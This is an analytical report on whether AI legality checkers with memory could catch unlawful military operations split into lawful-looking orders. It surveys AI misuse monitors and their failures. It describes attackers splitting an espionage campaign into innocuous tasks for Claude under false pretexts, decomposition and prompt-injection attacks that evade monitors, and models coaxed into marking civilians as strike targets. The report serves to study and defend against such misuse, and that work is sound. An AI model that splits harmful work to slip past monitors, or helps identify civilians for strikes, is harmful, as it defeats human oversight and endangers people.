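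The exact percentages should not be applied to a military checker, because the tasks are synthetic, the researchers constructed the lawful requests, and the results depend on how particular commercial models behaved in July 2026. The argument from the two worlds does not depend on these details.

The experiments also differ from Ostrel in that a complete set of pieces is harmful by definition, so a checker with perfect linkage can stop the last piece without any false refusals. In Ostrel, perfect linkage would show that the closed roads, the register and the buses belong to one operation, but that operation could still be a lawful evacuation. The checker would also need some evidence about shelter and return.

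False refusals can look insignificant when they are reported as a share of a large total. Sun and colleagues calculate that, in one mix of traffic where matching requests are rare, the checker with a single record for everyone would refuse only about 0.016 percent of all harmless requests. A headquarters could report that false refusals were a similarly small share of its total orders, but people waiting for buses in a town about to come under fire would still suffer most of the harm.

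### Evidence that could restore protection

Sun and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that their result does not cover because a service cannot derive them from the requests alone. Reliable links between identities are the most direct. Reputation, payment records, privacy-preserving credentials, records of who receives each answer, and trusted reports of what happened afterwards could also help show which requests belong together. Limits on the rate of requests would make repeated attempts harder.

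A service could also restrict what people can do with the answers. It could give each user permission for one defined task, limit the tools available, run programs in an isolated environment, or control when it releases results. For the two intelligence offices, the equivalent would be a review before anyone joins names to locations. That review would work even if the checker could not tell whether the offices were cooperating.

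Stronger identification reduces privacy and may exclude some legitimate users, and people may still find ways around it. In an armed force, extra approvals could also delay urgent orders.

Reports of outcomes would be especially useful in Ostrel. Someone at the shelter could confirm how many residents had arrived, which could expose a false promise of shelter within a day. The civil affairs team could also compare the people who came home with the register from order 2, but only much later, after the buses had taken the residents away.

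## How AI monitors perform with and without memory

Companies that sell access to language models already face customers who split harmful work into harmless-looking requests. These companies use monitors, AI systems that read another system's requests or actions and flag the harmful ones. Recent experiments compare monitors that see only one request or session with monitors that remember more. Almost all of this evidence comes from computer crime and other civilian misuse, so only part of it applies to military orders.

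### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

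People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. The group's software divided the rest into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, which did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software tracked the progress of each intrusion and combined the results, while the instances worked without the wider context. The headquarters in Ostrel likewise has context that the units receiving its orders lack.

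Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic does not explain its method in such detail, but it could hardly have mapped a campaign spread over several accounts without combining evidence from them.

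The case shows that a provider can reconstruct a split operation, but this one was unusually easy to notice because it involved so many requests. A headquarters that issued six orders in ten days would not stand out that way, and an investigation that took another ten days would end after the buses had left.

### Memory within one conversation

The simplest kind of memory covers only the current conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han et al., 2025) tests monitors with this kind of memory. After each request, the monitor rereads all the requests so far and judges whether they add up to a harmful goal. The dataset reportedly contains 4,634 tasks, and the best monitor has a reported defence rate of 93 percent.

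A defence rate means little without the false-alarm rate and the timing of the alarms. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the scoring for this dataset accepts any alarm up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. An alarm at the first innocent request would therefore count as a success.

To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues turned 582 harmful and 583 benign task sequences from the same dataset into conversations between a user and an AI agent. The sequences contain between three and thirteen requests. Each monitor could raise a false alarm in at most 10 percent of the benign conversations. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, they got these results:

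| What the monitor saw and judged | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation so far; the intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole conversation so far; the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation so far | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Memory clearly helped the monitors detect harmful conversations. It helped less with timing, where the monitor that assessed the combined intent of the tasks did worse than the one with no memory.

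#### What counts as a timely alarm

Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when the agent carries out the action that achieves the overall goal. The monitor's first alarm is timely if it falls inside this window.

In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that victims send back, and at message 68 it forwards the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm between message 25 and message 68 is timely. An alarm at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 would be too late because the agent would already have sent the data.

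Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The intent monitor's score depends partly on where the window is defined to start, because many of its alarms came at the user's message just before the window opened. When the score is adjusted for this, the intent monitor did about as well as the monitor that judged the agent's actions with the same memory.

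An early alarm can do harm, even when the alternative is a late one, because it comes when little evidence separates the unlawful operation from its lawful twin.

The window is also hard to apply to Ostrel. It closes when the buses leave, but it's not clear when it opens, because closing roads, registering residents and requisitioning buses are all lawful. An aggregate violation may have no identifiable first harmful act. A test would need lawyers to mark the point at which the evidence became strong enough, and they might disagree. Whether the checker should then block the order or ask someone about it is a separate choice.

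#### Reacting to the subject instead of the action

Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. In some, it refused at the first harmful step and so never did anything wrong. On most models, even the monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. These monitors seem to have reacted partly to the harmful subject. A military checker with this fault might flag a discussion in which a staff officer rejected forcible transfer.

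Another part of the benchmark covers instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as an email. The intent monitor was useless here, raising false alarms in at least 63 percent of benign conversations. The monitor that had the same memory but judged the agent's actions flagged 99.7 percent of all harmful conversations, and it flagged 94.9 percent of all harmful conversations in time. This would matter for an AI planner that reads intelligence reports, because the unlawful instruction might come from a document rather than a commander.

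The benchmark is synthetic. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions, and language models marked where the harm in split tasks began. When two models marked the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5 percent of them. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test data, which makes the timing results somewhat optimistic.

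### Memory across one user's sessions

A monitor that has no memory of earlier conversations cannot connect them with the current one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for a cover letter in one request and answers to interview questions in another. Honest applicants ask for the same things, so the provider could recognise the fraud only by examining many sequences of requests.

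The paper proposes that a provider store each user's past requests and answers and block the user if the accumulated evidence indicates misuse. It presents this approach as promising, but the approach only works if the user keeps using the same account.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that many existing tests could not show whether such a defence works. In one leading set of questions about dangerous knowledge, two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9 percent without refusing. If a model will answer a whole question, nobody needs to split it, and there is no reason for a monitor to flag the parts.

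The researchers therefore generated 4,800 harder and more openly harmful questions. They kept only those that capable models without strong safeguards agreed on, that safety-trained models refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. A test of split military orders would need a similar filter, because a checker that approves the unlawful operation when shown all of it needs better legal judgment before memory can help.

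#### A checklist that accumulates

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a simple form of memory. Experts first list the components each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the AI system produced and ticks any component it finds. All of a user's sessions share one list, and ticks stay on it. Magnet flags the user once a set share of any one attack's components is ticked.

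Magnet examines the system's outputs because users can lie about why they want something, while it is harder to disguise what they received.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. Their percentages match an even split of 168 harmful and 168 benign scenarios, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Harmful scenarios caught | False alarms |
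|---|---|---|
| Reads each session separately | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Reads the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any memory across sessions. Magnet caught only five more harmful scenarios than the detector that kept 20 messages, too small a difference to show much about which design is better. But Magnet held up better in a separate test that deliberately overloaded the detectors' memories.

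The alarms would also be less reliable in normal use than in the test, because misuse is normally rare. If 100 of 10,000 users were assembling something harmful, then at the rates in the table Magnet would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag about 354 of the other 9,900, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The test produced only six false alarms, too few for a precise estimate, but even at half that rate most alarms would still be false.

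The study covers only phishing and making an incendiary device. It assumes that the attacker uses one account and that experts have already listed the components of the attack. The detector could miss an attack that nobody had thought to describe.

### Memory across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that can connect requests from different accounts while the requests are still arriving. It works as follows:

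1. A language model reads each request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the average of each existing group of requests. It adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
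4. Each group keeps a store of suspicious requests without duplicates.
5. The monitor escalates a request if its score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal. It also escalates when enough earlier requests from other sessions in related groups are moderately suspicious and their highest scores add up to more than a set limit.
6. After an escalation, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

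Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9 and sends three related requests to review when each scores at least 0.3 and their total is at least 1.2. Requests with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 would each pass alone, but their total of 1.3 would trigger a review. The language model conducting the review could still classify them as harmless.

The grouping reduces computation because the monitor compares each request with a limited number of averages instead of every earlier conversation. About 99 percent of requests had almost no extra delay.

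#### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers used 50 hacking tasks, each split among several AI agents, and mixed the agents' conversations with benign ones from coding agents and web chats. They used GPT-4.1 mini to judge requests both with and without memory, so the difference in results does not come from a better model.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Memory across accounts | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
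|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Yes | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | No | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Yes | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | No | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Yes | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit of memory most clearly. To catch 85 percent of the campaigns, the monitor without memory had to refuse about twice as many benign conversations as the monitor with memory, which also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier.

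Still, at the lower false-alarm rate it missed about a third of the campaigns. A false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent would mean refusing about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations in one test stream. The advantage of memory also shrank as benign traffic grew.

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. This is a weak standard, because a checker that refused only the demolition order in Ostrel would count as having caught the operation, even though the residents were already gone.

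The benign conversations were also a general sample. The researchers did not describe matching them to the attacks, for example by including security testers who needed the same small tasks for lawful work. Sun and colleagues did include such lawful counterparts in their tests, and ordinary checkers with few false refusals stopped very few attacks. The 1.47 percent figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often such a monitor would block an attack's lawful counterpart.

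Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They found that related requests could end up in separate groups and that ambiguous requests could stay in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The monitor flagged more of the harmful requests as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer.

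Across these studies, splitting a harmful task often made models more willing to help with it and monitors less likely to notice.

### What applies to military orders

Requests that cannot be linked should be less of a problem for a checker inside one chain of command than at a company with millions of anonymous customers, because a commander cannot set up a new headquarters as easily as a hacker can open a new account. This assumes that the checker receives orders from all the headquarters involved.

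However, grouping by similar content would often connect the wrong orders. The bus order in Ostrel has more in common with bus orders elsewhere than with the order to stop fuel deliveries. The town's name might link the two, but one order could name the town while the other gives map coordinates. A checker would do better to link orders by place, date and headquarters.

The monitor that works across accounts also works only if at least some of the individual requests look slightly suspicious. If each of the six orders in Ostrel had a suspicion score of 0.05, the total would be 0.3, below the limit in the example above. Lowering the limit would send many ordinary orders for review. This is the main obstacle to using such a monitor for routine staff work, where each order may look normal.

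Magnet's checklist avoids that problem because a component needs no suspicion score. It would tick off road closures, buses and a register of residents, then flag the operation. But it would also flag the evacuation, which has the same components. A legality check would need some entries that lower suspicion, such as an order for shelter, which makes the operation more complete but also more likely to be lawful.

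A checklist whose ticks never expire can also combine unrelated orders into an operation that never took place. Over a year, a busy headquarters might requisition buses in March, register residents in June and close roads in October, all for different reasons.

A model may also do worse in a real headquarters than in a test. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that tests for military targeting should cover the whole system, including the data, the interface, the operators and the pace of work. A model that does acceptably in a fixed test may behave very differently when staff have thousands of outputs to process.

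### What military tests have measured

Two kinds of military test come close to measuring how memory affects a model's performance. In one, researchers track a model's decisions over a simulated conflict, and in the other, they ask a model to do one part of a targeting task.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each, one model controlled six fictional countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Drinkall assigned every strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

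The average value per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 20.5 in the middle turns and 27.7 in the last five. It was higher at the end than at the start for all three models. A check that reviews each order separately could not detect this trend.

However, the trend is not evidence of an aggregate violation, partly because strikes on civilian targets became more frequent later in the simulations, and many of those would be unlawful on their own. A good order-by-order check could have rejected a strike on a hospital at any turn. The 30 actions also included 15 kinds of strike, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison.

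The evaluation company Vals tested something closer to a split task in November 2026. It gave models from eight companies real and synthetic satellite and drone images. *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* (UA.News) reports that the models usually refused to decide on a strike, so the researchers asked them to mark possible targets or say whether people were visible. In some simulations, the researchers then showed the model what a strike had done. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets the first time they were asked.

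In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and all six were then struck. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the model then replied that its answers seemed to be "the confirmation step before strikes on people" and that it would stop. This alarm came too late by the standard of the harm window, because the model inferred the purpose of its task only after the researchers had shown it the consequences. But each of these strikes would be unlawful on its own, so the test splits a single attack into parts rather than an operation into orders.

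In one anecdote from December 2025, someone asked GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot, about a commander who orders a missile strike on a suspected drug boat and then a second strike on two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The prompt included all these facts, and the chatbot called the second order illegal, according to Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'*. If a weapons operator had received only an order to fire again at the same coordinates, that order would not have mentioned the survivors.

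#### The missing test

None of these military tests gives a model an unlawful operation split into individually lawful orders and measures whether the model recognises the violation. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

Tests that count refusals of openly unlawful requests do not measure whether a model can detect an unlawful operation split into lawful-looking orders. A model could refuse 98 percent of those requests and still approve all six orders in Ostrel. Drinkall also argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, because real conflict includes many legally doubtful decisions.

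A useful test would pair each unlawful operation with a closely matched lawful one. Lawyers would first confirm that the orders the two operations share are lawful when judged alone. Researchers would then show the checker each complete operation to find out whether it can tell the two apart when it has all the information. After that, they would mix the orders with unrelated ones and send them to the checker one at a time, first without a record of earlier orders and then with one.

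The result would have to cover both the unlawful operation and the lawful twin in each pair. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the checker stops 80 unlawful operations before the harm becomes irreversible but also stops 75 of the lawful twins. A test with only unlawful operations would show a success rate of 80 percent, even though the checker barely distinguished forcible transfers from evacuations.

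## What a legality checker would have to remember

A stateful check relies on a cross-order record, which stores information about past orders. The checker has to look up facts such as how many people are still in a town and whether anyone has arranged shelter for them, so storing only the texts of old orders would not be enough. No armed force is publicly known to keep such a record for legality checks. The design proposed below combines the elements courts look for in an aggregate violation with techniques from experiments on AI monitors.

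### Nine fields

The last column shows how staff might fill in the record for Ostrel's bus order, with invented details.

| Field | What the record stores | Entry for the bus order |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Headquarters and responsible officer | Ostrel headquarters, logistics officer |
| Parent order | The order or plan that this one carries out | Operation order 14 |
| Place | Names and map coordinates | Ostrel bus depot |
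| Time | Date of issue, start and end | Day 4, no end date |
| People affected | How many, whether civilian, and any group they belong to | 30 bus owners; passengers not stated |
| Stated purpose | The issuer's reason | "Transport" |
| Civilian harm | Expected harm, and later the actual harm | None expected |
| Legal basis | The rule or authority, and the document that contains it | An occupier's power to seize vehicles |
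| Duties still unmet | What the law requires next, from whom and by when | Return the buses and compensate the owners |

The stated purpose is the easiest field to falsify. If the record keeps it separate from the other entries, as Isak and Dressman recommend for AI monitors, a false purpose would not change the entries on people, harm and unmet duties, and the checker could look for conflicts between those entries and the stated purpose.

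Isak and Dressman also argue against reducing a history to one risk score. Nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking item will matter later, and an average hides a few relevant items among many ordinary ones. A legality record could use a version of their checklist adapted to legal elements, such as "civilians displaced" or "ground for evacuation stated". Some entries would have to be reversible, since a town is no longer evacuated once its residents return.

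### From a new order to a decision

The checker could use the record as follows:

```
when an order or report x arrives, or a deadline passes:
    if x is an order that is unlawful by itself: refuse it
    op = the operation x belongs to    # parent order, or place, time and issuer
    add x to op, unless it repeats an earlier entry
    update totals                      # people affected, harm expected and reported
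    update legal elements              # e.g. civilians displaced, ground stated
    open the duties x creates, close the duties x fulfils
    missing = duties that are due but have no order
    compare the best lawful and unlawful explanations of op,
        counting anything missing as evidence
    if anything is missing, or the unlawful explanation fits better: ask or hold
    otherwise: approve x
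```

The checker has to run when deadlines pass as well as when new orders arrive, because an order that was never issued can't trigger a check. Otherwise, in a month with no new orders, it might not detect that Ostrel's residents should already be home.

The checker also has to recognise repeated orders. The monitor built by Brown and colleagues removes duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each text. Any change to a text changes its hash, so this method would count a bus order as new if headquarters reissued it with a different start time. Matching by order number would work better.

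Comparing explanations is the least mechanical step, and a reviewer with a complete file may still do it badly. Isak and Dressman describe a benchmark in which coding agents introduce a security flaw through a series of harmless-looking work tickets. All the changes end up in one codebase, so a reviewer could read them together, as a lawyer could read all the orders in a headquarters' files. AI reviewers still approved roughly one in four of the flawed changes.

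"Ask or hold" covers responses ranging from asking the issuer a question to blocking the order, and the right choice depends on how much harm a delay would cause.

### The six Ostrel orders

Suppose Ostrel has 6,000 residents and the buses are due to leave on day 7. The checker might handle the forcible transfer like this:

| Day | Order | What the checker adds to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
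| 1 | 1. Close the side roads | Limits on residents' movement | Approve |
| 2 | 2. Register residents | Number of residents: 6,000 | Approve |
| 4 | 3. Requisition buses | Duty to return the buses | Approve |
| 6 | 4. Tell residents to leave | Civilians displaced; duties to provide shelter and bring them home | Hold: no ground for evacuation and no shelter order |
| 8 | 5. Stop fuel for the water pumps | Threat to the water supply | Hold: no report that the town is empty |
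| 10 | 6. Demolish damaged houses | Homes that residents would need on their return | Ask for the engineers' inspection of each house |

The first three orders rightly pass, because there is little reason yet to suspect anything. The checker flags a problem on day 6, while the residents are still in the town.

In the lawful twin, the temporary evacuation, headquarters records the expected fighting as the ground for evacuation and issues the shelter order on day 5, so order 4 passes on day 6. The checker still holds the fuel order on day 8 if the record does not show that everyone has left. That hold could be a false refusal. A report from the shelter that all 6,000 people on the register have arrived would release the fuel order. The duty to bring them home stays open, and the checker starts requiring order 8 once it receives a report that the fighting has ended.

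If the planners gave a false ground for evacuation and issued a false shelter order, the forcible transfer would also pass the check on day 6. The lack of arrivals at the shelter would expose it only after the buses had left.

### How much five ordinary orders prove

The hold on order 4 follows from a simple rule about shelter. When no single rule settles the matter, the checker needs a way to combine weak evidence, and Bayes' rule provides one. Suppose that in a given fortnight one headquarters is carrying out a forcible transfer for every 10,000 that are acting lawfully. Suppose also that each of Ostrel's first five orders is five times likelier from the unlawful headquarters than from a lawful one. If the orders are independent pieces of evidence, the odds of a forcible transfer are

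*1/10,000 × 5⁵ = 3,125/10,000 ≈ 0.31*

which is a probability of about 24 percent. One such order alone would give only 0.05 percent.

The 24 percent is too high because it treats the five orders as independent, when an evacuation needs all of them together. Suppose that a forcible transfer always includes all five orders, and that one in five lawful headquarters issues any given order. If the orders were independent, one in 3,125 lawful headquarters would issue the full set, or about three in 10,000. But if 50 of the 10,000 lawful headquarters are evacuating a town, about 53 will issue the full set. The chance that a headquarters with all five orders is carrying out a forcible transfer is then 1 in 54, or about 2 percent.

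The first calculation treats the five orders as separate clues, although they mostly reveal the same fact, that someone is moving the residents. Counting repeated orders would exaggerate the evidence even more. If headquarters reissued the bus order twice and the checker counted all three versions, that order would multiply the odds by 125 instead of 5.

The missing shelter order does help distinguish the forcible transfer from an evacuation. Suppose 48 of the 50 evacuations have a shelter order on record by the evening before departure, and the forcible transfer does not. If parent orders let the checker rule out the three coincidences, the remaining cases without a shelter order are one forcible transfer and two evacuations, so the chance of a forcible transfer is one in three.

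Based on these numbers, a checker that stopped every headquarters with all five orders would stop about 53 lawful ones for each forcible transfer it caught. If it waited for the shelter deadline and used the parent orders, it would stop two lawful ones for each transfer caught.

These inputs are all invented, and real ones would be hard to get. The frequency of forcible transfers is especially uncertain. If such transfers were ten times rarer, the final probability would drop from one in three to about one in twenty. A checker would therefore help a lawyer more by flagging "no shelter order for 6,000 people who leave tomorrow" than by reporting a probability.

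### Linking orders inside an armed force

Armed forces already record much of the information a checker would need to link orders together. A US operation order normally includes a number, the name of the issuing headquarters, the date and time, and a list of the documents it refers to. A fragmentary order identifies the order it changes. In principle, a checker could follow these references from the transport company's task up to the brigade's plan.

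The chain breaks when a company commander gives an order aloud and nobody writes it down. Armed forces could require the recipient to log spoken orders, but soldiers under fire will often do this late or not at all, so the checker would need to treat a gap in the record as a possible spoken order. In Ostrel, someone may have arranged the shelter by telephone, so the checker should ask before concluding that no shelter exists.

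Separate computer networks are another obstacle. US forces keep unclassified, secret and top secret material on different networks, and coalitions often add their own. The register of residents might be on an unclassified network while the operation order is on a secret one, where a checker on the unclassified network could not read it. A checker on the secret network could receive copies of the unclassified orders, but fewer people would have access to its findings.

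Commercial software can split the record again if different companies supply the planning, targeting and logistics tools, because each may give the same operation a different identifier. Contracts could require a shared order number and a common format. The armed force should also hold the record itself, so that it keeps the history when it replaces a supplier's software, as the Pentagon is doing with Claude.

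Wrong links between orders can hide a violation or create the appearance of one, as Sun and colleagues note, so the record should store the reason for each link. A shared parent order is strong evidence that two orders belong together. If they share only a town and a week, the link is weak. A weak link may justify a question to headquarters, but it would seldom justify holding an urgent order.

### A precedent from banking: totals and a ban on splitting

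US banks have long had to deal with customers who split transactions. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count toward the total.

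A fixed limit gives people a reason to stay below it. Someone could deposit $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday without exceeding the daily limit above which banks must file a cash report. US law therefore also prohibits structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid a report. Govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a prison term of up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that banks need not add up deposits from different days for the cash report, but such deposits are still structuring if the customer made them to avoid it.

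A legality checker would need both a running total and a ban on splitting orders to avoid review. Suppose a lawyer must review any order that displaces more than 500 civilians. A headquarters could move Ostrel's 6,000 residents without review by issuing twelve orders for 500 people each. A running total would trigger the review at the second order, whether the headquarters split the orders to avoid review or because each order covered one bus convoy. The ban would apply only to deliberate evasion, but it would still cover a commander who found a way to keep the running total from exceeding 500.

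The ban is harder to apply because it depends on purpose. FinCEN (2025) told banks that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a report. An order to move exactly 500 people would likewise be a weak reason to accuse anyone.

#### What the reports achieve

FinCEN received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The US tax agency's criminal investigators opened 11.7 percent of their cases because of a report to FinCEN. Cash reports started 9.2 percent of those cases, or only about 1 percent of all new investigations. But in 66.8 percent of new investigations, the main subject was already linked to a cash report.

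These figures suggest that automatic totals are more useful as a record for investigators to search than as an alarm. They don't show how often a cash report helped, since people who handle a lot of cash may be more likely to attract investigators anyway. A military record might be useful in the same way. Most running totals would lead to no action at the time, but a lawyer who already had doubts about Ostrel could find every related order in minutes.

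The daily total also covers only one bank. Registered banks are allowed to share information about suspected money laundering, but only about 1.4 percent of the year's suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing. If sharing order histories were voluntary, military software suppliers might rarely do it either.

Reporting on this scale is expensive. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a letter in which US lawmakers put the annual cost of complying with the wider anti-money-laundering law at $59 billion. They complained that banks spend the money on "liability mitigation" instead of finding real risks, and asked for higher reporting thresholds. Staff officers could likewise fill in nine fields to protect themselves without thinking about the operation.

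### How long to remember, and over what area

A checker that totals expected deaths over fixed periods can miss a cluster that spans two periods. Suppose it flags operations for review when expected civilian deaths in a calendar month exceed 40. A headquarters that expects 30 deaths in the last week of June and 30 in the first week of July would pass in both months. A rolling 30-day total would catch this case, but a headquarters that expected 35 deaths every 31 days would never trigger it. The law of armed conflict sets no such number, so exceeding the limit could only prompt a review.

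For many entries, an event is a better end point than a date:

| Entry | Keep it active until |
|---|---|
| Damage to power, water or hospitals | Someone confirms the repair |
| Detention of a civilian | The person is free and the family has an answer |
| Evacuation | The residents are home |
| Harm from strikes that depend on one another | The operation ends |
| Repeated measures against one group | A long rolling period passes without another |
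| Legal authority for a campaign | It expires or the government withdraws it |

Closing old entries prevents the checker from combining unrelated orders issued months apart. Investigators may still need them years later, since the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecutions. An armed force could move closed entries to a sealed archive that the checker does not use for routine decisions.

Choosing the area over which to total damage is just as difficult. Administrative borders are a poor guide to harm, because a power station in one district may supply a hospital in the next. It would make more sense to total the damage for everyone who depends on the same hospital, power supply or water plant, even when several headquarters caused it. That total would show how badly the next strike could hurt people who have already lost services, but it should not replace the proportionality assessment.

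A checker could also temporarily lower its limits in a dangerous area. A companion statute, published on govinfo, lets the Treasury require extra records from businesses in a particular area. According to PolicyRisk, one such order covered money services businesses in listed counties and ZIP codes near the southwest border from 7 March to 2 September 2026. They had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, rather than only those above $10,000, and keep the records for five years. Similarly, an armed force might require a review of any order that affects food or water in a besieged town, and return to its normal limits when the siege ends.

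### The Chinese Wall: past access limits later access

A checker with memory can block a dangerous combination without judging anyone's purpose. Financial firms use a rule of this kind, known as a Chinese Wall, to keep one client's secrets from analysts who advise its competitors. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned the rule into a mathematical model.

The model groups competing companies into conflict classes, and an analyst may open the files of only one company in each class. A new analyst can choose any oil company, but once she opens that company's files, the system blocks her from every other oil company's. She can still open a bank's files, since the bank is in a different class. To apply the rule, the system keeps a table of who has opened which files.

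Brewer and Nash contrasted this with the standard military model of the time, which compared a document's classification with a person's clearance and approved categories. In their example, a manager wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's files. The analyst's clearance does not show whether she has already read a competitor's files, so the manager needs her access history.

The rule would suit the intelligence office that buys phone locations and then a marketing list of names and addresses. If both datasets were in one conflict class, an officer who had opened the locations could not open the names. Two officers with one dataset each could still try to combine them through a shared folder. Brewer and Nash addressed this by also restricting where people may write information after reading a company's confidential files.

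They also insisted that the access history follow the person, because otherwise an analyst could open a competitor's files through a different program. For AI planners, the history should follow the office that runs the agents. If each agent had a separate history, one agent could read the locations and another the names, and neither history would show that the office had both.

The wall blocks lawful combinations as well as unlawful ones. It would stop the security office that wants to warn its soldiers, unless someone could approve an exception. It also covers only information that people obtain through the system. It would be a poor choice for Ostrel, because every evacuation may need roads, buses and a register together.

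### Tampering with the record

A commander who plans an unlawful operation has a motive to change the record. The system could make changes detectable by storing with each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone altered or removed an old entry, the hashes would no longer match. At least one copy should be outside the commander's control, since someone who could change every copy could also recalculate the hashes.

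This protects entries only after someone has made them. It cannot detect a false shelter order or a spoken order that nobody logged, so the checker would still need reports from people outside the headquarters. An enemy who broke into the system might also add false demolition orders to make a lawful evacuation look like a forcible transfer and so leave the residents in danger.

The record should include orders that the checker refused or the issuer withdrew. In tests by Sun and colleagues, attackers who adapted their requests based only on which ones the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for attackers who used a fixed approach. If a headquarters revises an order until the fifth version passes, a reviewer should be able to see all five versions.

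### A record more sensitive than its parts

The six Ostrel orders might each be harmless in enemy hands, but together they could reveal when thousands of people will be on the northern road and which part of the front the headquarters expects to defend. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that none of the items reveals alone and that connection itself meets the standard for secrecy. A cross-order record consists largely of such connections.

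Classification would limit who could read the checker's findings. The transport company's commander, for example, might not be cleared to see why the checker held an order. The checker could send the commander a narrower question, such as which order provides shelter for the passengers, without revealing the rest of the plan.

*Classification of Compilations of Information* points out that secrecy has unavoidable drawbacks, so officials should classify only information that warrants protection and that they can keep from an adversary. An enemy drone over Ostrel can see the closed roads and the buses, so officials have less reason to hide those entries than the unit locations and plans that connect them.

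Secrecy could also protect the people responsible for a violation. The executive order prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. But the prohibition depends on the official's purpose, and an official may have a genuine security reason to classify a record that also contains evidence of a crime. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge improper classification and requires agencies to protect them from retribution. These provisions help only if someone outside the group planning the operation has access.

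The record would also endanger civilians if it leaked. To detect a pattern of detentions, the checker needs a record of each detainee's group, and a list of names by ethnic group would help anyone who wanted to persecute the people on it. For most purposes, the checker could work from counts, such as weekly detentions per group. A separate office could hold the names and release them only when a reviewer needed to examine individual cases.

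## When a system should object, and to whom

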